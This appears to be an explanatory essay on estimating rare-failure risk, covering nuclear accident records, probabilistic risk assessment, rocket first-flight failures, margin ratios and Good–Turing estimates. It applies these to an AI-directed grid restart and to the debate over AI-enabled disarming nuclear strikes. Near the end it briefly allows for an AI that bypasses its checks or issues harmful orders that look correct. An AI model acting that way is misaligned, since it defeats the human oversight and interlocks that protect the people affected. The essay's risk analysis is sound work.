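Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents, which makes the observed rate four times the 1975 prediction, and note that the first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. They also point out that only Fukushima came from a danger that analysts had understood, and that one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. This is a reasonable defence of how the 1975 study handled the dangers it included, but it is of little use to a planner, who needs the chance of an accident from any cause.

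### Raju's case against the industry's figures

In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014), the physicist Suvrat Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors by the end of 2012. Raju used this record to challenge published estimates for new reactors, which were much lower than the record suggested. Westinghouse had estimated the chance of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at about 1 in 2 million per year, Areva had estimated 1 in 1.4 million for its EPR, and Indian officials had given 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

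Raju started by treating all accident rates as equally likely, then revised them with Bayes' theorem. If T is the number of reactor-years and λ the claimed rate, the claim implies λT accidents on average. When λT is small and n accidents have happened, the probability that the true rate is no higher than the claimed one is about:

(λT)^(n + 1) / (n + 1)!

For the AP1000, λT is 0.0078, and the formula gives a probability of 3 in 10²⁵ for eight accidents. Counting Fukushima as one accident reduces the total to six and raises the probability to 3 in 10¹⁹, which is still negligible. The argument hardly depends on how the accidents are counted, unlike the test of the 1975 prediction.

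This result depends on treating the new reactors like the old ones, since none of the eight accidents involved an AP1000 or an EPR. To address this, Raju repeated the calculation with an accident rate that falls as the industry gains experience. With six accidents, the probability for the AP1000 rose only to 1 in a trillion.

But Raju also assumed that safety had improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. The AP1000's claimed rate is about 1,000 times lower than the observed rate. With improvement limited to 50-fold, the claim could be true only if the earliest reactors had also been very safe, which the accident record contradicts. The result therefore depends heavily on the 50-fold limit, and Raju notes that readers can choose another.

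The operating record shows that the manufacturers' figures would be far too low for the reactors that have run so far, but it cannot show whether a new design is 1,000 times safer. By the rule of three, confirming the AP1000 figure would take about 6 million reactor-years without core damage, roughly 400 times as many as all the world's reactors had accumulated by 2012.

Raju's objection to the method itself is easier to accept. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

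### The regulator's reply

The NRC responded to such criticism in a set of questions and answers, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). It found that recent estimates of accident frequency from worldwide statistics ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The highest came from dividing the three Fukushima accidents by 1,900 reactor-years at boiling-water reactors with similar containment structures. Another estimate was based on 11 accidents, including some at early experimental plants.

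Their main objection is that these calculations treat reactors as interchangeable. Reactors differ in design, site and operation, and owners have changed them after accidents and earlier PRAs. In American PRAs, the chance of core damage averages about 1 in 20,000 per year and ranges from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000. That average equals the 1975 prediction largely by coincidence, because the 1975 study did not estimate the chance of core damage from earthquakes, internal fires or floods.

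Siu and colleagues also calculated a rate from American experience alone. With one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. The average PRA estimate falls within this range, so it is consistent with the American record, but an estimate 16 times as high would also fall within it.

A weakness of the reply is that it relies partly on PRA results to show how much reactors differ, although the accuracy of PRA is the point in dispute. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between PRA and the accident record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. They also acknowledge that estimates have fallen because of better models as well as safer plants. In the mid-1990s, PRAs implied a 10% chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States within ten years. By 2016 the figure was 5%.

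*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) gives one reason the estimates might be too low. The usual calculation multiplies the rate of disturbances by the share of time that the safety systems are unavailable. The result is too low if disturbances are more common when those systems are down. Suppose a plant has 0.1 disturbances a year in calm weather and 1.1 a year in storms, which occur 10% of the time. Its backup is unavailable 1% of the time in calm weather and 10% of the time in storms. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0038 accidents a year, but the true rate is 0.0119, about three times as high.

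Critics of PRA have counted other accidents as well as meltdowns. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared PRA results with 99 nuclear accidents and incidents and found that PRA underestimated the frequency of those costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), almost all statistical studies have found that PRA greatly underestimates the risk. These studies draw on the same few severe accidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

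### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than meltdowns, so analysts can use them to check whether safety has changed. They use a PRA model to estimate the chance that each near miss would have led to core damage, then add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years. Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years, two near misses each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing core damage and ten each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total is 0.03, which gives a core damage rate of about 1 in 33,000 per reactor-year.

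Wheatley and colleagues applied this to American reactors and found that the risk had fallen about a hundredfold since Three Mile Island. The NRC had estimated a rate of about 1 in 430 for the decade before that accident. Near misses in recent years supported PRA estimates below 1 in 10,000. Western Europe and Canada had similar rates to the United States after 1979. Japan, South Korea and India would have too, without the Japanese accidents and near misses caused by earthquakes and a tsunami.

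This is the best evidence that current PRA estimates for American reactors are about right, but it relies on PRA for the chance that each incident would have become an accident. Wheatley and colleagues also report that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the significant American near misses between 2000 and 2010. They warn that their method may understate rare events more severe than a plant's design allows for, such as the Fukushima tsunami.

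Rose and Sweeting (2016) reached a gloomier conclusion from core-melt accidents alone. They estimated one core melt in every 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from experience. They wrote that, at that rate, the world could have more than one core melt within the next decade. No power reactor had one in the following nine years, but the chance of that was about one in three even at their estimated rate. With so few accidents, a real improvement would be easy to miss. Near misses are therefore more useful for judging the trend, although accidents are a better guide to dangers that the models leave out.

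### Different teams, the same plant

Accidents are too rare to test most estimates directly, but several teams can assess the same plant separately. If their answers differ by a factor of 100, most of them must be badly wrong.

In the late 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra had 11 teams assess an ammonia storage plant. About ten years later, seven teams assessed another ammonia plant in the ASSURANCE project. In both exercises, the teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude. The teams had used different failure data and made different assumptions about the plant. Analysts who predicted the errors of reactor crews in the Halden simulator disagreed by similar amounts.

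The ASSURANCE teams that ranked accidents by probability largely agreed on the order, even though their figures differed. Teams that ranked accidents by consequences alone reached quite different conclusions. A probabilistic risk assessment may therefore be more reliable for deciding which danger to tackle first than for estimating the total risk. A planner who hires only one team won't see this disagreement, and the team's reported uncertainty range may not cover it.

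### The first uses of a new system

Rockets provide much more data on failures than crewed spacecraft or reactors do. Worldwide, 390 of the 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999 failed. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that entered service in that period. About 28% of the first few launches of each system failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of all launches.

Early failure rates varied greatly between rockets. The American Atlas failed in ten of its first 19 flights, and Thor failed in five of its first ten. Thor's successor, Delta, had a much better early record because engineers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in Thor.

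More recent rockets have done better. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports 15 failures in 151 first and second flights between 1980 and 2017, or about 1 in 10. The count includes only developers that already had at least five successful launches. Many of the "new" rockets were existing models with a different upper stage or extra boosters, so a completely new design may well be riskier.

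Cross and Vesely also estimated the risk for a hypothetical rocket with three first-stage engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines. They combined the early failure rates for each type of component according to how many of each the rocket had, which gave a 13% chance of failure on the first flight. After ten flights without a failure, their estimate fell to 1 in 75, or about 1.3%. The component failure rates are rough because each is based on three or fewer failures.

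PRA tends to miss this early risk because it usually describes a mature rocket. Cross and Vesely say it leaves out or underestimates design errors, poor quality control, faulty installation and unexpected effects of the environment. Williams and colleagues reviewed more than 50 failures and other serious incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and traced most of them to human mistakes. A table of component failure rates would not have included, for example, the sequence of mistakes behind a Titan launch failure in 1999. Someone entered a wrong constant in the flight software of the rocket's upper stage. The software checks did not catch it, the tests used default values instead of the flight values, and launch-site staff who noticed something odd did not pursue it. The stage tumbled and left a military satellite in a useless orbit.

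Rockets became more reliable because engineers found the cause of each failure and removed it. Across the rockets that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the chance of failure halved about every 40 flights. The Shuttle's first 24 flights all brought their crews home, but they led to no such improvement. Success by itself does not make a system safer, and people can learn the wrong lesson from it. An operation that happens only once, such as the first restart of a grid under an AI system's direction, has the risks of a first flight, with no later attempt that could benefit from what went wrong.

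NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel applied this lesson to the Space Launch System and Orion, the rocket and capsule for the Artemis lunar programme. In 2014, the panel warned that the actual risk could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. It wanted NASA to keep a healthy margin between the PRA result and the highest risk NASA would accept. The rocket and capsule first flew together in November 2022, without a crew, a precaution NASA had not taken with the Shuttle. The flight succeeded, but one success is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

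## Allowing for failures that nobody modelled

An unmodelled pathway is a way to fail that a risk assessment omits or badly underestimates. Nobody can calculate the risk from such pathways directly, but an estimator can allow for it. If the operation resembles earlier systems, their records suggest how much models usually underestimate the risk. If the claimed risk is extremely small, the chance that the analysis is wrong matters more. If testers have run the operation many times under realistic conditions, they can use the number of problems that appeared only once to estimate how much they have yet to see.

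### Margin ratios from spaceflight

The margin ratio is the risk from unmodelled pathways divided by the risk from modelled ones, so with a ratio of 4, the total risk is five times the modelled risk. Benjamin and colleagues published guidelines for choosing a ratio, adapted from a system safety handbook by NASA (2014). The last column of the table applies these guidelines to the version of the grid example in which the human approver's misses depend heavily on the second AI's.

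| Margin ratio | When it applies | Main evidence | Chance of a failed restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 real uses of the same or an equivalent system, with a failure rate that has levelled off | Shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights | 10% |
| About 1 | New system, little time pressure, familiar technology, safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta | 20% |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety; or significant time pressure and new technology, with safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle if it had started with its later improvements | 28% |
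| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle | 42% |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond the designers' knowledge, and safety far behind cost or schedule | Soyuz and Molniya | 67% |

A rigid management hierarchy also counts against a system.

The calculation multiplies the cumulative hazard, which is 0.11 when the modelled chance of failure is 10%. If the ratio of unmodelled to modelled failures is 1, the hazard doubles to 0.22 and the chance of failure becomes 1 − e^(−0.22), or 20%. A ratio of 4 raises the hazard to 0.55 and the chance of failure to 42%. Multiplying the probability itself would work for small risks, but at a ratio of 9 it would give more than 100%.

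The starting point is 10% rather than 2% because a full PRA already includes common-cause failures. The guidelines apply only to a full PRA, so an analyst would first have to add the equipment faults and false alarms that the grid calculation leaves out, which would raise every figure in the last column.

NASA wanted to set targets for designers. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 100 and the unmodelled risk is 4 times the modelled risk, the modelled risk must be no more than 1 in 500.

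#### Where the ratios come from

For later Shuttle flights, Benjamin and colleagues again compared the risk in NASA's final model with and without the lessons of the two accidents. Just before the 25th flight, the risk was about five times as high with those lessons as without them, so the ratio of added risk to the risk without them was about 4. Before the 87th flight, the risk was about three times as high with the lessons included.

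The early rockets had no PRA, so the researchers compared early failure rates with later ones. Atlas failed about five times as often at first as it did later. The researchers attributed a factor of 1.6 to the gradual reduction of known risks and the remaining factor of 3 to faults that nobody had recognised, which gives a ratio of unrecognised to known risk of 2. The same reasoning gave a ratio of 9 for Soyuz and Molniya, which the Soviet Union developed in a great hurry. Without an early PRA, nobody can check how the researchers divided the risk between known and unrecognised faults.

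The guidelines cite Delta, the improved successor to Thor, as evidence for a ratio of about 1. But Delta showed almost no excess risk, which implies a ratio near 0. A ratio of about 1 is still sensible for a planner whose system has no failed predecessor to learn from.

Evidence from other fields is thinner. In one set of records, hydro-mechanical equipment initially failed at up to 12 times its mature rate. For Army helicopters, missiles and radar, the factor was up to 6. Benjamin and colleagues halved these factors to 6 and 3 to allow for better technology, which leaves an excess of 5 and 2 times the mature rate. They also note that Apollo, the Shuttle and two space telescopes cost three to five times their original estimates. Optimism and schedule pressure may well distort estimates of both cost and risk, but cost overruns can't show how large a safety margin should be.

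#### When the ratio misleads

Using a ratio means assuming that lowering the modelled risk also lowers the unmodelled risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a good safety measure often protects against more than the danger that prompted it. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the same inspections could reveal damage from small meteoroids. But they accept that a narrow fix does not protect against other dangers.

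Suppose the planner of the grid restart assumes a ratio of 4 between unmodelled and modelled hazard, then replaces the first AI with one that makes a tenth as many errors. The modelled hazard falls from 0.11 to 0.011. Applying the ratio again would give a 5% chance of failure. But if the new AI doesn't affect the unmodelled pathways, their hazard stays at 0.44 and the chance of failure is 36%. The planner should therefore keep the allowance at 0.44 when an improvement reduces only the modelled hazard.

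The ratios also describe systems at the start of a long series of uses. If the risk halves about every 40 flights, as it did in the rocket programmes, 125 flights reduce it to roughly a tenth. This fits the guideline that a system with that much experience needs no margin. An operation that happens only once can't improve through repeated use. Drills can provide some of the same improvement if the team corrects the faults they reveal, but only for faults that a drill can reproduce.

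Cross and Vesely avoid ratios by combining the PRA result with the failure rate of similar systems on their first flights:

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × p₁

Here p₀ is the PRA estimate, p₁ is the early failure rate, and f runs from 1 for an untried design to 0 for a mature one. Upper-stage engines failed in about 2% of early uses. For an engine that had already flown on other rockets, Cross and Vesely set f at 0.12. If the PRA estimate for that engine were 1 in 1,000, the combined figure would be about 1 in 300. The combined figure is a weighted average, so it doesn't count the same risk twice. Cross and Vesely gave new flight software no credit for earlier flights, so its f would be 1. The method requires a record of first attempts, and no such record exists for grid restarts directed by AI.

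### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Multiplying by 5 or even 10 does little to correct an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000. A margin ratio of 4 would have raised the NASA managers' figure for the Shuttle only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. For very low estimates, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, recommend a different correction. They point out that an analysis gives the chance of failure only on the condition that its argument is sound. The overall chance is:

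P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of failure at 1 in a million. The planner thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of failure if it does. The result is:

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

That is 11 in a million, and ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw.

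The correction greatly raises the lowest estimates of failure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify so low an overall chance of disaster.

#### How likely a flaw is

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. One analysis of medical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Risk analysts have more time, so Ord and colleagues consider 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable estimate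 for them. At that rate, an assessment with 200 such calculations would have an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake, though most mistakes would not change the answer much.

They also examined a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which put the risk of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

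The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a serious gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be alive to notice if it hadn't. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. This corrected limit was lower than the original one, so a flawed argument for safety doesn't make disaster likely.

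#### How likely failure is if the argument is flawed

The chance of failure if the analysis is flawed is the hardest number to find. Ord and colleagues say that few people would dispute how little we know about it in the collider case. A planner can start from what seemed likely before the analysis, such as the failure rate of first attempts at similar operations, which is about 1 in 10 for new rockets. Using that figure instead of 1 in 100 would raise the corrected estimate from 11 in a million to about 100 in a million. The corrected estimate is only as reliable as this guess, but almost any plausible guess shows that the original 1 in a million is too low.

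Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate might equally mean the true risk is lower, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. They also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. In their example, even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that planners should take a 1-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the remaining 10% would still raise the estimate about a hundredfold.

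For the grid restart, the correction is small. If the planner thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the assessment has a serious flaw, and an even chance that the restart fails if the assessment is flawed, the estimated chance of failure rises by less than half a percentage point.

A second, independent argument reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If each of two arguments for the 1-in-a-million claim had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, and the correction for flawed arguments would be almost zero. But arguments can share causes of failure, just as valves can. If a tenth of the flaws affected both arguments, the overall chance of failure would be about 2 in a million.

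### Why the two corrections overlap

The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows why a planner should not simply apply both corrections. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The missing reaction was both an unmodelled pathway and a flaw in the argument. A margin ratio and a flawed-argument correction would each have allowed for it, so applying both would have counted it twice.

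For a claimed risk of 1 in a million, a ratio of 4 raises the estimate to 5 in a million, and the flawed-argument formula raises it to 11 in a million. Applying both would give 15 in a million but count some of the same mistakes twice. The ratio suits a moderate risk, such as 1 in 10 or 1 in 500, when the system resembles those in the guidelines, while the formula is better for a tiny claimed risk that depends on a long argument. An analyst could use both only by defining "flawed" narrowly, for example as containing an arithmetic mistake, and using the ratio to cover every missing pathway.

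### Problems seen only once

Both methods take their figures from outside the operation. Test records can provide an estimate from within it. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula, which he credited to Alan Turing, for the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The formula works because any observation, had it come last, would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record. The share of such observations is f₁/n.

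Suppose a team runs 500 practice restarts in a simulator and classifies each by its main problem.

| Main problem | Practice restarts |
|---|---|
| None | 470 |
| Late meter readings | 14 |
| A breaker that would not close | 8 |
| Two other kinds, seen twice each | 4 |
| Four other kinds, seen once each | 4 |

The next practice restart has an estimated 4/500, or 0.8%, chance of bringing a new kind of problem. A related formula, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice, suggests that at least four more kinds have not yet been seen.

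A new problem won't necessarily make the restart fail. If no practice restart collapsed, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.6% on the collapse rate in the simulator, lower than 0.8%. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging the event tree, because it shows how often operators might meet a problem the tree leaves out.

#### Experience in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the formula to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Ecologists use the same mathematics to estimate how many species they have missed in a forest, and *STADS* treated each path through the software as a species. In a test of a widely used image library, 447 paths had appeared exactly once after 12 hours and 64 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours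 and 125 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million.

Rushby argued in 1992 that tests of software give little reason to trust untested cases. A bridge responds smoothly to a slightly heavier load, but a program can behave very differently on a slightly different input. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme answers that estimating the chance of failure from tests does not require similar inputs to behave alike. That is correct, but the tests and the later inputs must come from the same source.

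#### How far off the estimate can be

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to reports from people trying out new software. They call the result a conservative upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1%, against a true figure of 7.7%. But the estimate was below the truth in 43% of the simulated samples, so a planner with only one set of tests can't treat it as a safe limit.

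*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee on the size of the error that holds whatever the mix of kinds. With 95% confidence, the estimate from N independent observations is within this distance of the truth:

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N)

For the 500 practice restarts, the guaranteed margin is 23 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true figure anywhere from 0% to about 24%. Guaranteeing a margin of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 26 million runs. The error is usually much smaller than the guaranteed margin, which has to cover the worst possible mix. Newer estimators, such as those in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), are designed to reduce the bias and the typical error.

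The answer also depends on how finely the analyst divides the problems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measured how much of a wearable sensor's use fell into situations with fewer than five examples in the data. Defining situations by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, as well as the type of activity, raised their number from 14 to 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. If the grid team recorded the exact load on every line, every practice restart would be a new kind and the estimate would be 100%. The team should therefore fix the categories before the tests, separating problems that would require different responses.

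#### When real use differs from the tests

Refining the formula cannot account for failures that the tests could never produce. For example, a simulator might treat substation batteries as always charged, but in a real blackout the batteries run down and breakers stop responding. That failure would never appear in the simulator, so it would add nothing to f₁ however many times the simulator was run. Böhme notes that his own estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

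Testers can also make the estimate wrong by changing how they search. Ten minutes into Böhme's test, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the statistical forecast for the 15-minute mark was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer adjusts its inputs when it finds something new. The estimates also depend on testers recognising problems. If a harmful order looks correct, the team will record it as "none".

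Good–Turing estimates suit a system with many recorded runs under conditions close to real use, such as an AI that proposes orders during routine power-grid switching. They are much weaker evidence about the first restart after a blackout.

### Do hardware ratios suit AI?

Under the guidelines, an AI-directed restart would probably have a ratio of about 4, because it combines new technology with urgency. If its developers and operators put safety ahead of speed and cost, the ratio would be about 2. But the guidelines are based mostly on rockets, and the ratio for an AI could be higher or lower.

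One argument for a larger ratio is that an AI's failures are hard to list in advance. Jackson and colleagues say this is partly because advanced systems have open-ended abilities and can improve suddenly. Unusual situations may also be too varied to test fully. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the situations dangerous to a driverless car are individually very rare but extremely numerous, finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much. In that case, correcting each fault as it appears would lower the total risk only slowly. Retraining could also introduce new faults, whereas rocket engineers could usually replace a bad valve without changing the rest of the design.

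There are also reasons for a smaller ratio. The restart AI has a bounded task, and a physical interlock can block a dangerous order whatever caused it. Simulated restarts are far cheaper than rocket launches, so the team can find and correct many faults before the first real use. However, simulated runs do not count towards the guidelines' 125 real uses.

The way analysts measure an AI's errors matters even more. Analysts build the estimate in a rocket PRA from separate parts and can easily miss interactions between them. An error rate for a whole AI includes every wrong order in the test, even if nobody understands why the AI gave it. Some of the risk that would be unmodelled in a rocket is therefore already in the AI's error rate of 1 in 100, and applying a ratio of 4 could count it twice. This argument is strong for errors that the tests can reproduce, but it doesn't cover situations missing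 from the tests or an AI that bypasses its checks.

Without realistic tests and strong interlocks, a margin ratio of 1 is hard to justify for the restart, and 4 is a reasonable starting point. That is a judgement by analogy, because nobody has measured a margin ratio for AI operations. To measure one, researchers would need assessments written before a series of bounded AI operations, a count of every attempt, and a record of which failures each assessment had included at a realistic probability. Jackson and colleagues report that even near misses in AI are poorly documented.

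Such a study would also need to record many failures. Suppose researchers recorded 50 independent failures and found that 40 came from unmodelled pathways. The ratio of unmodelled to modelled failures would be 4, but chance variation alone would leave a plausible range of about 2 to 8. For the grid restart, the chance of failure would be 28% at the low end of that range and 63% at the high end.

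## The dispute over confidence in an AI-enabled disarming nuclear strike

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on another country's nuclear weapons at full scale, and retaliation for a failed attempt could destroy many of the attacker's cities. Nuclear deterrence depends on that danger. As long as each side has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack, neither can expect to gain by attacking first. Scholars disagree about whether advanced AI could make a leader confident enough to attempt a disarming strike.

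### The argument from untestability

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think a state is unlikely to be confident that an AI-enabled disarming strike would work. They told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that the attacker would have to succeed against every part of the other side's arsenal at once. A partial success might be worthless, since one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker could not try the strike beforehand, partly because a realistic test might look like the start of a real attack. The other side would also keep changing its defences.

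Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that every attempt to deceive the system had failed, and then risk the country on that belief. According to the organisation's summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), even a strike that was 95% effective would leave 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, which could still do the United States enormous damage.

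The argument is much older than today's AI. In the early 1980s, many American officials feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of the country's land-based missiles. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, replied that the usual calculations assumed a nearly flawless attack. An attacker can test its own weapons in peacetime only a limited number of times and in gentler conditions than a war, and it cannot test how well the other side's missiles are protected. Nobody had tested some of the most important effects. Officials quoted the probable result to two significant figures, but Bunn and Tsipis thought the evidence supported only a range, from 50% to 90% of the missiles destroyed. With so much at stake, they argued, a leader would consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one.

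### A hundred tasks

The compounding formula gives the chance that a strike succeeds everywhere at once. Suppose a strike consists of 100 independent tasks and fails if any one of them fails. The figure of 100 is illustrative and not taken from any real plan.

| Success rate for each task | Chance that all 100 succeed | Average number that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
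| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

If each task succeeded 99% of the time, which would be excellent for most military equipment, the strike would still have less than an even chance of complete success. For a 99% chance of complete success, each task would have to work 9,999 times in 10,000. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take about 30,000 failure-free trials of each task under realistic conditions.

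Dependence between the tasks could raise or lower the chance of complete success. If one AI system supplied the information for all 100 tasks, they might all succeed or fail together. With a 99% success rate for each task, the chance of complete success could then be as high as 99%, but in the other 1% of cases every task would fail. If the attacker instead had only enough resources to succeed at 99 of the tasks, one would always fail, and the strike as a whole would never succeed.

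A shared error is also hard to measure in advance. Bunn and Tsipis explain that random errors average out over a large attack, as they would over thousands of rolls of a die. But when the same error affects every weapon, the attack "provides only a single trial". Suppose an attacker has measured a 99.99% success rate for each task, but estimates a 1 in 10 chance that the other side has deceived the AI in a way that would ruin the strike. If the chance that every task succeeds without such deception is 99%, the chance of complete success is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. Making every task perfect would raise it only to 90%.

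### An opponent who adapts

A nuclear rival would change its defences in response to a threat, whereas a power grid does not change in response to the restart plan. A success rate measured against the rival's current defences therefore applies to conditions that the rival is trying to change.

Suppose each of the 100 tasks has succeeded 99.9% of the time in peacetime exercises, which gives a 90% chance of complete success. If the opponent then introduces a new kind of decoy that lowers the success rate to 90% for ten of the tasks, the chance of complete success falls to 32%. The attacker could not predict this drop from its records, because the decoy was not in them. A planner can correct a failure rate for a new mix of familiar cases, but an opponent has a strong incentive to create unfamiliar ones and may save its best deception for a crisis.

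The 1991 Gulf War shows how far reported success can differ from the truth. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) recounts that the American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile missile launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. A later official survey could not confirm that the coalition's aircraft had destroyed any. Most, and perhaps all, of the objects they hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers to the sensors.

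Sensors and analysis have improved greatly since then, and Loss cites scholars who consider the case a poor guide to modern technology. American forces prepared far more thoroughly for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but no Iraqi missiles of that type appeared, so nobody found out whether the preparations would have worked.

### The opposing case

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, agrees that a disarming strike would have to meet several demanding requirements at once, but argues that meeting them has been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design and engineering work and cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a large AI lead could then build sensors, weapons and defences faster than its rival could afford to respond.

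Stronger missile defences would also make it less necessary for every task to succeed, because they could stop some of the surviving weapons. In the 100-task example, suppose each failed task leaves the opponent with one weapon, and the defences independently stop nine in ten of those. The chance that no weapon gets through rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if each task were one-tenth as likely to fail. But nobody could test those defences against a real retaliation either, and an error in the information behind the strike might affect them too.

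Bunn and Tsipis warned that technology could weaken their argument, because an uncertainty of 10% or 20% in a weapon's performance matters little once the weapon performs twice as well as it needs to. They expected greater confidence, combined with fewer civilian deaths, to make a first strike more tempting.

These arguments show how the chance of success might rise, but they are less useful for explaining how a leader would know it had. Whether this gap matters depends partly on how sure of success the leader needs to be.

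### How much certainty a leader would require

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would look worthwhile. Let π be the chance that it succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of carrying it out. The leader would have to value success at more than:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

The chance of success an attacker would require rises with the damage that retaliation would do. If retaliation would kill 50 million of the attacker's own people, the expected toll of a strike with a 99% chance of success would still be 500,000 deaths among them.

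The formula treats waiting as safe. In a crisis, a leader might believe that the other side is about to attack, and Loss warns that a "good enough" strike could then seem the best way to limit the damage. Suppose the leader puts the chance of an attack at w and expects an attack to do as much damage as retaliation would. If we ignore the cost I, striking looks less harmful than waiting whenever w is greater than 1 − π. If the strike had a 90% chance of success, it would look less harmful than waiting to a leader who put the chance of an attack above 10%.

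That calculation leaves out the people the strike would kill in the other country, and the fear behind it may be mistaken. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned.

People also disagree about what counts as success. Many academics hold that if even a tenth of a large arsenal survives, the attacker faces a catastrophe, so the chance of complete success is the figure that matters. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been part of American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They would focus more on the average number of failures in the table, which is only one at a success rate of 99%. Winter-Levy calls this a political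 question rather than a technological one, and more accurate estimates would not settle it.

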